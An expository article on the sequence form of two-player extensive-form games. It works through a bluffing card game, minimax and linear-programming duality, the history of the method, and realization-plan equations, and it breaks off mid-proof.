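# The sequence form of extensive-form games and the computation of equilibria in two-player zero-sum games

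## What does it mean to solve a game with hidden information?

The sequence form is a compact way to describe a game in which players take turns and do not see everything that has happened. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree of moves and traditionally solved it by listing every complete plan a player might follow, but that list can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. The sequence form replaces the plans with the strings of moves each player can make through the tree, and a player never has more of these than the tree has nodes. When two players have exactly opposed interests and neither forgets anything, they can find optimal play by solving a single linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software handles well. The program is about as large as the tree. According to von Stengel's *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (1999), the idea arose separately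 in work by Romanovskii (1962), Selten (1988), Koller and Megiddo (1992), and von Stengel (1996).

Optimal play is harder to define when a game has hidden information. In chess, both players see the whole position, and every position has a move at least as good as all the others. In poker, as Koller and Pfeffer explain in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, a player who always does the same thing with the same cards gives away information that an opponent can use. This problem arises even in a very small bluffing game.

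### A bluffing game and its tree

Player 1 is dealt an ace or a queen, each with probability 1/2, and player 2 always holds a king. Both players know this, but only player 1 sees which card was dealt. Player 1 either checks or bets. After a check, the players compare cards, and the player with the higher card wins 1 from the other. After a bet, player 2 either folds and loses 1, or calls, in which case the player with the higher card wins 2.

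In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson analyze the general version, which allows any ante, bet size and probability of a winning card. It closely resembles some real hands. In five-card stud, for instance, player 1 may show a five, six, seven and eight, with one card face down, against a visible pair of kings. Player 1 wins with a hidden four or nine and loses with anything else.

An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree. Play starts at the root, each branch is a move, and each leaf gives the payoffs. In the bluffing game, chance selects the ace or the queen at the root with known probabilities. Player 1 decides at the two nodes below the root, and player 2 decides at the node below each bet. Including the six leaves, the tree has eleven nodes.

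| Card | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | check | – | +1 |
| Ace | bet | fold | +1 |
| Ace | bet | call | +2 |
| Queen | check | – | −1 |
| Queen | bet | fold | +1 |
| Queen | bet | call | −2 |

The tree alone does not show what each player knows. Player 2 sees a bet but not the card behind it, so she cannot tell her two nodes apart. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot distinguish. Every node in the group must offer the same moves, since otherwise the player could tell them apart, and the player must use the same strategy at all of them. Player 2 has one information set with two nodes. Player 1 knows his card, so he has two information sets with one node each. Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves. In rock-paper-scissors, one can let player 2 move second, with all three of her nodes in one information set.

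### Plans, coin tosses and memory

A pure strategy fixes one move at each of a player's information sets. Player 1 has four pure strategies, because he has two possible moves with the ace and two with the queen. Player 2 has two, call and fold. The normal form of the game is a table of the expected payoffs for every pair of pure strategies. For example, if player 1 bets both cards and player 2 calls, player 1 wins 2 half the time and loses 2 half the time, so his expected payoff is 0.

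| Player 1's plan | Player 2 calls | Player 2 folds |
|---|---|---|
| Bet ace, bet queen ("bluff") | 0 | 1 |
| Bet ace, check queen ("honest") | 1/2 | 0 |
| Check ace, bet queen | −1/2 | 1 |
| Check ace, check queen | 0 | 0 |

Players can randomize in two ways. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws a complete plan before the game and then follows it. A behavior strategy gives a separate probability distribution over the moves at each information set, so the player randomizes anew at each decision. Balko (2025), in *Algorithmic game theory*, describes a behavior strategy as a vector of distributions and a mixed strategy as a distribution over vectors.

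Mixed strategies contain more detail than is needed to describe how a player plays. If player 1 chooses each of his four plans with equal probability, he bets half the time with an ace and half the time with a queen. The same is true if he tosses a coin to choose between always betting and always checking. Since he only holds one card at a time, no opponent could tell these two mixed strategies apart. Both correspond to the same behavior strategy, which needs just two numbers, the probability of betting an ace and the probability of betting a queen.

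This translation works whenever the player has perfect recall, meaning that he never forgets his own earlier moves or anything he once knew. Formally, for any two nodes in the same information set of the player, the paths from the root contain the same moves by that player in the same order. Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behavior strategy that reaches every leaf with the same probability, whatever the opponent does. Foo and Schipper (2025) state the theorem as an equivalence, so every game without perfect recall has a mixed strategy that no behavior strategy can match.

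The proof in *Lecture 13* (Sakos, 2025) shows where perfect recall is needed. The behavior probability of a move is the total probability of the plans that contain the move and all the player's own moves leading up to it, divided by the total probability of the plans that contain those earlier moves. If the divisor is zero, the player never reaches that information set, and any probabilities will do. The division makes sense only if the player's earlier moves are the same at every node in the information set, which perfect recall guarantees.

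Balko gives a small game in which no behavior strategy can reproduce a particular mixed strategy. A lone player chooses A or B, forgets the choice, and then chooses X or Y. If the player tosses a coin in advance to pick between the plans "A then X" and "B then Y", each of those outcomes occurs half the time and the other two never occur. No behavior strategy can do this, because it randomizes separately at each choice, and the second randomization cannot depend on a forgotten choice.

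### Why player 1 has to bluff, but not too often

When nothing is hidden, backward induction solves a game tree. It starts with the decisions closest to the leaves, picks the best move at each, records the resulting payoff at that node, and repeats this one level up until it reaches the root. If player 1's card lay face up, backward induction would have player 2 fold against an ace and call against a queen. Player 1 would therefore check his queens and lose 1, win 1 with his aces, and break even on average.

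With the card face down, backward induction cannot complete its first step. Player 2 should fold at one of her two nodes and call at the other, but she must make the same choice at both. The better choice depends on how likely each node is, given that player 1 has bet. That depends on how often he bets a queen, a decision higher up in the tree that backward induction has not yet reached. His decision also depends on how often she calls.

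No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because one player can always do better by switching. If player 2 always calls, player 1's best response is the honest plan, which wins him 1/2 on average. Against the honest plan, she should always fold, which reduces his average to 0. If she always folds, he should bluff with every queen, which wins him 1. If he always bluffs, she should always call, which returns them to the first case.

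Randomization ends this cycle. Player 1 loses nothing by always betting an ace, because a bet earns him 1 or 2 and a check earns 1. With a queen, a check costs him 1. If player 2 calls with probability *q*, a bet with the queen earns him −2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 3*q* on average. Betting and checking the queen are therefore equally good for him when 1 − 3*q* = −1, which gives *q* = 2/3.

Now suppose player 1 bets every ace and one queen in three. In six deals he gets, on average, three aces and three queens, so he makes four bets, three of them with an ace. If player 2 calls a bet, she loses 2 with probability 3/4 and wins 2 with probability 1/4, an average loss of 1. If she folds, she also loses 1. She is indifferent too, so she is willing to call with probability 2/3.

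With these strategies, player 1 wins an average of (2/3)·2 + (1/3)·1 = 5/3 with the ace and loses an average of 1 with the queen, for an overall average of 1/3 per deal. His average loss with the queen is the same whether or not he bluffs, so bluffing gains him nothing directly. He profits because player 2 has to guard against bluffs and so calls his aces two times in three. Hiding his card gains him 1/3 per deal compared with the face-up game.

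The general formulas of Ferguson and Ferguson give the same numbers. They also show that, with these stakes, player 2's calling rate is 2/3 for any probability of an ace below 3/4, and only player 1's bluffing rate changes. Above 3/4, player 1 bets with every card and player 2 always folds.

### Equilibrium and value

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A randomized strategy is a best response only if every pure strategy it uses with positive probability is itself a best response. A player who mixes two moves in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent between them, which is the reason for the indifference conditions above. Betting one queen in three and calling two bets in three meets these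 conditions and is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the bluffing game.

The game is also zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player can therefore take a more cautious approach and choose a strategy by how much it guarantees, whatever the other player does. A max-min strategy for player 1 maximizes his worst-case expected payoff, and a min-max strategy for player 2 minimizes her worst-case expected loss. In the bluffing game, pure strategies leave a gap between these two values, because player 1 can guarantee himself at most 0, while player 2 can only limit her expected loss to 1/2, by always calling.

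Von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomization always closes this gap. By his minimax theorem, in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the largest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee with a mixed strategy equals the smallest expected loss that player 2 can guarantee with one. This number is the value of the game, here 1/3. Solving a zero-sum game means finding its value, a max-min strategy for player 1, and a min-max strategy for player 2.

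Such strategies also form an equilibrium, and each player can choose one without consulting the other. Suppose a game with value *v* has several equilibria. Player 1's strategy in any of them guarantees him at least *v*, and player 2's strategy in any of them holds him to at most *v*. If he plays his strategy from one equilibrium and she plays hers from another, his payoff is therefore exactly *v*. Neither player can do better by switching strategies alone, so the new pair is also an equilibrium.

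This argument fails when the players' interests are not opposed. In one of Sakos's examples, player 1 chooses X or Y, and player 2, who does not see the choice, answers A or B. X and A give player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 2, while Y and B give them 2 and 3. Both pairs are equilibria. If each player aims for the equilibrium they prefer, they end up at X and B, where both get 0.

A max-min strategy also loses nothing when the opponent learns it. Koller and Pfeffer stress this advantage for game-playing programs, whose opponents may read the code or work out the strategy through long testing. Player 1 can announce that he bluffs with a third of his queens, and player 2 can do no better than before, as long as the result of each random choice stays secret. In games that are not zero-sum, announcing a strategy can change the outcome. Stackelberg equilibrium describes this situation,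 in which one player commits first and the other responds.

### Linear programs and duality

A linear program is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. A common form is to maximize *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b* and *x* ≥ 0, given a matrix *A* and vectors *b* and *c*. For example, *x* could list production quantities, *c* the profit per unit of each product, each row of *A* the amount of one raw material needed per unit of each product, and *b* the available stock of each material. A vector *x* is feasible if it satisfies the constraints.

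Every linear program has a dual. The dual of the program above is to minimize *b*·*y* subject to *A*ᵀ*y* ≥ *c* and *y* ≥ 0, with one variable *y* for each constraint of the original. For any feasible *x* and *y*, *c*·*x* ≤ *y*·*Ax* ≤ *b*·*y*, so *b*·*y* is an upper bound on the value of the original. This is weak duality. A deeper result, strong duality, is that if both programs have feasible solutions, both have optimal ones, and the two optimal values are equal. An optimal solution of the dual can therefore be used to prove that a solution of the original is optimal.

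The bluffing game shows both programs at work. Since betting the ace is never worse than checking it, only the first two rows of the payoff table matter. Let player 1 use the bluff plan with probability *p* and the honest plan with probability *h*. Any mixed strategy of player 2 yields an average of what calling and folding yield, so a payoff that player 1 secures against those two is secure against everything. His problem is to

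- maximize *u*
- subject to *h*/2 ≥ *u* (in case player 2 calls),
- *p* ≥ *u* (in case she folds),
- *p* + *h* = 1, with *p* and *h* nonnegative.

More bluffing helps against folds and hurts against calls, so the best *p* makes the two guarantees equal. Solving *h*/2 = *p* and *p* + *h* = 1 gives *p* = 1/3, *h* = 2/3 and *u* = 1/3.

Player 2 has her own program. She calls with probability *c* and folds with probability *f*, and she minimizes *w* subject to *f* ≤ *w* (against the bluff plan), *c*/2 ≤ *w* (against the honest plan) and *c* + *f* = 1. The solution is *c* = 2/3, *f* = 1/3 and *w* = 1/3. This program is the dual of player 1's, and its solution proves that he can never guarantee more than 1/3. If we multiply his first inequality by her calling probability, 2/3, and his second by her folding probability, 1/3, and add them, we get (*h* + *p*)/3 ≥ *u*. Because *h* + *p* = 1, *u* is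 at most 1/3.

The same construction works for a payoff table of any size, so the minimax theorem follows almost immediately from strong duality. Von Stengel (2022) recounts in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* that George Dantzig explained his new ideas about linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, and von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that duality and his minimax theorem were equivalent. Dantzig's 1951 proof that the minimax theorem implies duality had a gap, which Adler closed in 2013 and von Stengel later closed with a more direct argument.

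### What "efficient" means, and for what input

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. If the number of steps grows like the cube of the input size, doubling the input multiplies the work by eight, whereas if it grows like 2 to the power of the input size, adding a single unit of input doubles the work. Computer scientists usually call polynomial-time algorithms efficient and exponential-time algorithms inefficient. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so a game that can be written as a linear program of moderate size counts as tractable.

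A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly given the right evidence. NP includes thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so particular instances of an NP-hard problem can still be easy. *The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Koller and Megiddo, 1992) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for max-min strategies in games with perfect recall, and proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff.

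The input in these results is the game tree, which can be far larger than the rules that generate it. Koller and Pfeffer built a system called Gala that generates the tree from a description about as long as the rules in English. One of their examples is blind tic-tac-toe, in which a player may put either an x or an o in any empty square, and the opponent learns which square it was but not which mark. The description takes fewer than twenty lines. There are 18 options for the first move, 16 for the second, 14 for the third, and so on, which makes about 186 million ways to fill the board, ignoring that some games end early. Even an algorithm that runs in time linear in the size of the tree would have to process a tree on that scale.

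## Why were such games hard to solve before the sequence form?

Before the sequence form, game theorists could not solve many games whose trees had only a few hundred nodes, let alone blind tic-tac-toe, whose tree is too large for almost any method. They could represent a randomized strategy in two ways, and both made computation difficult. Optimal mixed strategies can be found by linear programming, but the number of variables can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Behavior strategies need only one probability per move, but the expected payoff is not a linear function of those probabilities.

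### Too many plans

A player with *k* information sets and two moves at each has 2ᵏ pure strategies, because each additional information set doubles the number. Von Stengel, in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, counts 13 information sets and 8,192 pure strategies in a simplified poker game of Kuhn's. If player 1 in the bluffing game receives one of 20 different cards instead of an ace or a queen, the tree has 101 nodes, which are the root and five nodes for each card (player 1's decision, player 2's decision and three leaves). But player 1 must decide whether to bet on each card, so he has 2²⁰ pure strategies, more than a million.

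Some of the plans on such a list are usually redundant. Suppose a player faces up to ten decisions in a row and can stop or continue at each. He has 1,024 pure strategies, but if he stops at the third decision, his plan for the fourth makes no difference. The reduced normal form merges pure strategies that differ only at information sets which the player's own earlier moves rule out. In this example, it leaves eleven strategies, one for stopping at each of the ten decisions and one for never stopping.

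In the 20-card game, the same merging achieves nothing. Player 1 sees his card before he makes any move, so his own play cannot rule out any of his 20 information sets. Two information sets of a player are parallel if he makes the same moves to reach both, so they differ only in what he has learned about chance or the opponent's moves. He has to plan for both, so the numbers of options multiply. If he has three ways to continue from one and four from the other, he has twelve combined plans.

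Parallel information sets also arise in games without cards. *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) studies games in which two players take turns choosing between two moves. Each player knows all earlier moves except the opponent's latest one. If the game lasts nine moves, player 1 has 171 information sets and therefore 2¹⁷¹ pure strategies.

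Merging shortens this list greatly, because each choice he makes rules out half of his later information sets. Under any one plan, he could face one information set at his first move and one at his second, since he has not yet learned anything about player 2's play. By his third move he knows her first one, so he must prepare for two cases, then four at his fourth move and eight at his fifth. That makes 16 binary choices, or 65,536 reduced strategies. The same count for player 2 gives 15 choices and 32,768 reduced strategies. The tree has 512 leaves, but its payoff table would have more than two billion entries.

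| Moves in a play | Tree nodes | Reduced strategies, player 1 | Reduced strategies, player 2 | Sequences, player 1 | Sequences, player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 63 | 16 | 8 | 23 | 11 |
| 7 | 255 | 256 | 128 | 87 | 43 |
| 9 | 1,023 | 65,536 | 32,768 | 343 | 171 |

On the smallest of these trees, the reduced normal form is the more compact description. But in a tree with *N* nodes, player 1 has roughly 2 to the power √*N*/2 reduced strategies. This number grows more slowly than in the card game, where the exponent is proportional to *N*, but still faster than any fixed power of *N*. From eight moves on, von Stengel and colleagues could not store the matrix that their normal-form algorithm needed, even though they had picked this class of games because merging strategies works fairly well in it.

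### Payoffs that are products

Behavior strategies avoid the exponential growth in the number of pure strategies. In the 20-card game, player 1 needs only 20 numbers, a betting probability for each card, and his expected payoff against a fixed opponent is linear in them. But when a player moves more than once on the way to a leaf, the payoff is no longer linear, because the probability of making all those moves is the product of their individual probabilities.

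One of von Stengel's examples shows how this happens. Player 2 can open with a move *a*. Player 1 then chooses *L*, which ends the game and pays him 5, or *R*. After *R*, player 2 chooses *p* or *q*, and player 1, without seeing which, chooses *U* or *V*. Write *X* for player 1's probability of a move and *Y* for player 2's. His expected payoff begins

5·*Y*(*a*)·*X*(*L*) + 10·*Y*(*a*)·*X*(*R*)·*Y*(*p*)·*X*(*U*) + 15·*Y*(*a*)·*X*(*R*)·*Y*(*p*)·*X*(*V*) + …

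If we fix player 2's strategy, her probabilities become constants, but the second term still contains *X*(*R*)·*X*(*U*), a product of two of player 1's unknowns.

This can stop a search for the best strategy too early. Suppose player 2 always plays *a* and then *q*. Then *R* followed by *U* gives player 1 a payoff of 20, and *R* followed by *V* gives him −5. If he plays *R* with probability *r* and *U* with probability *u*, his expected payoff is 5(1 − *r*) + 20*ru* − 5*r*(1 − *u*). At *r* = *u* = 0, he gets 5. A small increase in *r* lowers his payoff, because *V* almost always follows. A small increase in *u* alone changes nothing, because he never reaches the choice between *U* and *V*. A method that looks for small improvements would therefore stop here, although *r* = *u* = 1 gives him 20. Concave functions are easier to maximize because they have no such false peaks. This payoff is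 not concave, because halfway between the two points, at *r* = *u* = 1/2, he expects 6.25, which is less than 12.5, the average of 5 and 20.

Against a fixed opponent, player 1 can avoid the problem by working backward from the leaves. He finds that *U* is the right move after *R*, and then chooses *R*. But a max-min strategy has to do well against an opponent whose best response depends on player 1's probabilities, so player 1 has no fixed payoffs to work backward from.

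The remedy is to treat the product *X*(*R*)·*X*(*U*) as one unknown, the probability that player 1 makes both moves in the sequence *RU*. The payoff is then linear again for each player, and the number of unknowns stays small. Researchers arrived at this idea several times over three decades, most of them without knowing of the earlier work.

### Romanovsky's three pages

The first was Romanovsky, a mathematician at Leningrad State University whose name English-language references usually spell Romanovskii. His three-page paper, *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (Romanovsky, 1962), appeared in a Soviet journal. Game theorists now call complete memory "perfect recall". The journal received the article in December 1961, which is probably why von Stengel sometimes dates the result to that year.

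Romanovsky built on constrained matrix games, in which the players choose weights for the rows and columns of a payoff table and the weights must satisfy additional linear equations. Charnes had shown in 1953 that linear programming solves the zero-sum version. Romanovsky turned a game tree with perfect recall into a constrained matrix game that is, as von Stengel points out, equivalent to the sequence form. Romanovsky was therefore the first to prove the central theorem, that a linear program about as large as the tree solves the game. In 1970 Yanovskaya extended the work by weakening the assumption of perfect recall.

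Neither result had much effect in the West. According to von Stengel, the English-speaking community overlooked both publications until shortly before 1999, even though Romanovsky's article had been translated into English. No one in 1962 could have presented the theorem as a polynomial-time algorithm either, because it was not yet known whether linear programs could be solved in polynomial time. Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method can do this.

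### Wilson generates plans as needed

In the West, the next advance was Wilson's *Computing Equilibria of Two-Person Games from the Extensive Form* (1972), which still used the normal form but avoided writing most of it down. It started from the algorithm of Lemke and Howson (1964), which finds an equilibrium of any two-player game in normal form, zero-sum or not. The algorithm proceeds in steps called pivots. In a typical pivot, one player, say player 2, begins to use a pure strategy she was not using. Its probability rises, while her other probabilities adjust to keep player 1's current strategies equally good. The pivot ends when one of her strategies drops to probability zero or when a strategy that player 1 was not using becomes as good as the ones he is using.

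The second of these events is expensive to detect, because player 1 may have millions of unused strategies. Wilson's procedure, as von Stengel describes it, goes as follows:

1. Ignore player 1's unused strategies and compute how far the pivot would go if only player 2's probabilities limited it. This gives a tentative mixed strategy for her.
2. Compute player 1's best response to that strategy directly from the game tree.
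3. If the best response pays no more than the strategies he already uses, the pivot is correct.
4. Otherwise the pivot went too far. Add the condition that this one response must not beat his current strategies, compute the shorter pivot, and return to step 2.

Step 2 can use backward induction, which failed in the bluffing game, because player 2's strategy is now fixed. This determines the relative probabilities of the nodes within each of player 1's information sets. Player 1's own earlier moves don't affect these probabilities, because perfect recall ensures that the same moves of his lead to every node in the set.

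Wilson's algorithm stored only the pure strategies in use, which Wilson called an "ordinarily small portion" of the normal form, but it did not guarantee that this portion would stay small. According to von Stengel and colleagues, it was also slow, because a single pivot can require many best-response computations.

### One player at a time, then both

Selten came across the linear structure in 1988 while correcting and extending earlier work on evolutionary stability, the ability of a strategy to resist invasion by rare mutants. He defined strategy spaces and payoffs in terms of sequences because linearity made proofs easier, and von Stengel notes that computation was not his purpose.

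Koller and Megiddo did have computation in mind, and their 1992 algorithm was the first to run in polynomial time, if we set aside what Romanovsky's theorem implies. They described player 1's strategy by the probabilities of his sequences, which must satisfy a set of linear equations, but they kept pure strategies for player 2. Player 1 then maximizes a number *v* such that his strategy earns at least *v* against each of player 2's pure strategies. This linear program has few variables but may have exponentially many inequalities.

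The ellipsoid method can handle this because it doesn't require the full list of inequalities. It keeps track of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains the solution, and tests the point at the center. If the center violates an inequality, the method uses that inequality to determine which side to discard. If the center satisfies them all, the method discards the side where *v* is lower. It then encloses what is left in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. The number of rounds depends on the number of variables and the length of the numbers involved, but not on the number of inequalities.

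The method requires only a quick way to find a violated inequality or confirm that none exists, which optimizers call the separation problem. Koller and Megiddo solved it with the same best-response computation that Wilson had used. In the bluffing game, suppose the center represents betting every card and a guaranteed payoff of 1/2. Player 2's best response is to call, which holds player 1 to 0, so the inequality for calling is violated. If her best response leaves him with at least *v*, so do all her other strategies, and a single pass through the tree is enough to check exponentially many inequalities.

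The result settled the theoretical question, but the ellipsoid method is notoriously slow in practice. Von Stengel removed the need for it by describing both players by sequences, first in a 1993 report and then in an article. The article, *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996), proposed the sequence form under that name, as a strategic description with "linear instead of exponential complexity". With sequences in place of player 2's pure strategies, duality yields a linear program in which the number of inequalities is also at most proportional to the size of the tree. Any standard solver can handle this program, including the simplex method, which Dantzig developed in the 1940s. Von Stengel had independently rediscovered Romanovsky's theorem, in a form that people went on to use.

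Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel then worked together, presenting the approach at a computer science conference in 1994 and publishing a fuller treatment in 1996, directly after von Stengel's article in the same journal. Their main addition was a method for games that are not zero-sum. For these, the sequence form leads to a linear complementarity problem, which is a set of linear constraints with the extra condition that certain pairs of quantities are never both positive. This problem is also about as large as the game tree, and they proved that Lemke's 1965 algorithm solves it.

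### Why a few plans are enough

Wilson had observed that players ordinarily use few of their pure strategies. In 1996 Koller and Megiddo showed that players never need to mix more pure strategies than the game tree has leaves. Any mixed strategy can be replaced by an equivalent one within this limit, which reaches each leaf with the same probability as the original, whatever the opponent does.

The 20-card game gives an idea of why. Suppose player 1 wants to bet each card with its own probability. If he tosses a separate coin for each card, he mixes over as many as 2²⁰ plans. But as with two cards, nobody can observe whether the tosses are independent, so he can instead draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and plan to bet exactly those cards whose betting probability exceeds it. Each card is still bet with the right probability. As the random number rises from 0 to 1, cards only drop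 out of the plan, so at most 21 different plans occur. In the original game, this method gives the familiar equilibrium, in which he bluffs if the number is below 1/3 and plays the honest plan otherwise.

The general proof uses one linear equation for each leaf. The probabilities of all the pure strategies that allow play to reach that leaf must add up to a given weight. If more strategies have positive probability than there are equations, we can shift probability among them without violating any equation until one strategy's probability reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most as many strategies as there are leaves. The leaf equations already make the probabilities add up to 1, because once we fix what chance and the opponent do, each pure strategy leads to exactly one leaf.

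Koller and Megiddo built this clean-up procedure into Wilson's algorithm. This gave the algorithm the guarantee it had lacked, though it still needed many best-response computations. The result also helps with the harder task of finding every equilibrium of a two-player game, even one in which players forget. A player with *k* binary information sets has 2ᵏ pure strategies, so there are about 2 to the power 2ᵏ sets of strategies that the player might mix. If the player needs to mix no more than *m* strategies, where *m* is the number of leaves, the number of possible sets falls to roughly 2 to the power *km*. Koller and Megiddo used this to obtain the first algorithm for the task that takes only exponential time.

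## How does the sequence form write down strategies and payoffs?

The sequence form treats each product of a player's move probabilities as a single unknown. These unknowns must satisfy linear equations, because not every list of numbers can arise from such products. There is only one equation for each of the player's information sets, plus one more. The payoffs go into a matrix with a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's.

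### Sequences

Exactly one path leads from the root of a game tree to any node. A player's sequence at that node is the list of that player's own moves on the path, in order. If the player has not moved yet, it is the empty sequence, written ∅. Moves at different information sets count as different even if they share a name. In the bluffing game, player 1 therefore has five sequences: ∅, betting with the ace, checking with the ace, betting with the queen and checking with the queen. Player 2 has three: ∅, call and fold.

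Perfect recall keeps the number of sequences small. It requires a player to have the same sequence σ(*h*) leading to every node of an information set *h*. Any nonempty sequence ends with a move *c* at an information set *h*, and the moves before *c* must be σ(*h*). The last move therefore determines the whole sequence, so a player has exactly one sequence for each move, plus the empty one. In the nine-move games described earlier, player 1 has 171 information sets with two moves each, which gives 1 + 342 = 343 sequences.

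A player who forgets his earlier moves can have more than one sequence ending in the same move. In Balko's example, a player forgets whether he chose A or B, so his later move X ends two sequences, AX and BX.

### A game to work through

Neither player moves twice in the bluffing game, so it cannot show everything about the sequence form. The next game uses the tree from the example in von Stengel's lecture slides that produced the products of unknowns, except that chance makes the opening move instead of player 2. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel used a tree of this shape in 1994. Chance chooses *a*, *b*, *c* or *d* with probability 1/4 each, to keep the arithmetic simple, and the payoffs are the same as in the slides.

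- After *a*, player 1 chooses *L*, which ends the game, or *R*. After *R*, player 2 chooses *p* or *q*, and player 1, without seeing which, chooses *U* or *V*.
- After *b*, player 1 chooses *C* or *D*, and the game ends.
- After *c*, player 1 again chooses *C* or *D*, because he cannot tell *b* from *c*. Player 2, without seeing his choice, then chooses *s* or *t*.
- After *d*, the game ends at once.

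Player 1 has three information sets and seven sequences: ∅, *L*, *R*, *RU*, *RV*, *C* and *D*. Player 2 has two information sets and five sequences: ∅, *p*, *q*, *s* and *t*. The tree has twelve leaves.

| Chance | Player 1's sequence | Player 2's sequence | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *L* | ∅ | 5 |
| *a* | *RU* | *p* | 10 |
| *a* | *RV* | *p* | 15 |
| *a* | *RU* | *q* | 20 |
| *a* | *RV* | *q* | −5 |
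| *b* | *C* | ∅ | 10 |
| *b* | *D* | ∅ | 20 |
| *c* | *C* | *s* | 20 |
| *c* | *C* | *t* | 50 |
| *c* | *D* | *s* | 30 |
| *c* | *D* | *t* | 15 |
| *d* | ∅ | ∅ | 5 |

### Realization plans

A realization plan gives each sequence σ a weight *x*(σ). *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (2023) defines this weight as the probability that the player makes all the moves in σ, given that chance and the other players make the moves that allow them. In the example, *x*(*L*) = 1 means that player 1 always plays *L* when he gets the opportunity, although chance gives it to him only one time in four.

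For a behavior strategy, the weight of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves. For a pure strategy, the weight is 1 if the strategy prescribes every move in the sequence, and 0 otherwise. For a mixed strategy, it is the total probability of the pure strategies that prescribe every move in the sequence.

Suppose player 1 mixes three pure strategies. He uses (*R*, *U*, *C*) with probability 1/2, (*R*, *V*, *D*) with probability 1/4 and (*L*, *U*, *D*) with probability 1/4. Adding up the strategies that contain each sequence gives this plan:

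| Sequence | ∅ | *L* | *R* | *RU* | *RV* | *C* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The strategy (*L*, *U*, *D*) prescribes *U* but adds nothing to the weight of *RU*, because it also prescribes *L*.

These weights follow a pattern. *L* and *R* together have the weight of ∅, the sequence that leads to the choice between them. *RU* and *RV* together have the weight of *R*, and *C* and *D* together have the weight of ∅. In general, a realization plan satisfies

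- *x*(∅) = 1,
- for each information set *h*, the sum of *x*(σ(*h*)*c*) over all moves *c* at *h* equals *x*(σ(*h*)),
- *x*(σ) ≥ 0 for every sequence σ.

Teachers often picture the equations as probability flowing down the tree of the player's own decisions. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, illustrates this with a three-card poker game, also due to Kuhn. Each player holds a jack, queen or king, and player 1 begins by checking or betting. If he checks and player 2 bets, player 1 must fold or call. Suppose that, holding a jack, he checks with probability 0.1 and then folds to a bet with probability 0.8. The check has weight 0.1, which splits into 0.08 for checking and folding and 0.02 for checking and calling.

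The flow splits where the player makes a choice, but unlike water in a pipe, it continues in full along every branch where the player learns something. Player 1 begins with weight 1 whether he holds a jack, a queen or a king, so the weights of his six possible first moves add up to 3. The realization plan only describes what he does with each card, and the probabilities of the cards are included in the payoffs.

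### The equations in matrix form

It is convenient to collect player 1's weights in a vector *x* and write his equations as *Ex* = *e*. The matrix *E* has one column for each sequence. Its first row stands for *x*(∅) = 1, and each further row stands for one information set, with 1 for every move there and −1 for the sequence leading there. The vector *e* has a 1 at the top and zeros below. In the example:

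| Row of *E* | ∅ | *L* | *R* | *RU* | *RV* | *C* | *D* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | | | | | | 1 |
| *L* or *R* | −1 | 1 | 1 | | | | | 0 |
| *U* or *V* | | | −1 | 1 | 1 | | | 0 |
| *C* or *D* | −1 | | | | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Blank cells are zeros. Player 2's realization plan *y* satisfies *Fy* = *f* and *y* ≥ 0, where *F* and *f* follow the same rule:

| Row of *F* | ∅ | *p* | *q* | *s* | *t* | *f* |
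|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | | | | 1 |
| *p* or *q* | −1 | 1 | 1 | | | 0 |
| *s* or *t* | −1 | | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These matrices are mostly zeros, even in large games. Each nonempty sequence has a single 1 in its column, and each information set adds a single −1, so the number of nonzero entries is the number of moves plus the number of information sets plus one. *E* has 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 nonzero entries.

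### Why the equations are enough

Koller and Megiddo (1992) and von Stengel (1996) showed that a vector *x* is the realization plan of some mixed strategy exactly when *Ex* = *e* and *x* ≥ 0. Any vector that an optimizer finds under these constraints therefore represents a strategy that the player can use.

The proof of the first direction starts with a pure strategy. The empty sequence contains no moves that could conflict with the strategy, so its weight is 1. At any information set *h*, the strategy picks exactly one move. If the weight of σ(*h*) is 1, the sequence that adds this move also has weight 1, and the sequences that add other moves have weight 0. If the weight of σ(*h*) is 0, all its extensions have weight 0. The equation for *h* holds in both cases. The plan of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the plans of pure strategies, so it also satisfies the equations, because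 they are linear.

For the other direction, take any *x* that meets the constraints and build a strategy from it. At each information set *h* where *x*(σ(*h*)) is positive, let the player choose move *c* with probability

*x*(σ(*h*)*c*) / *x*(σ(*h*)).

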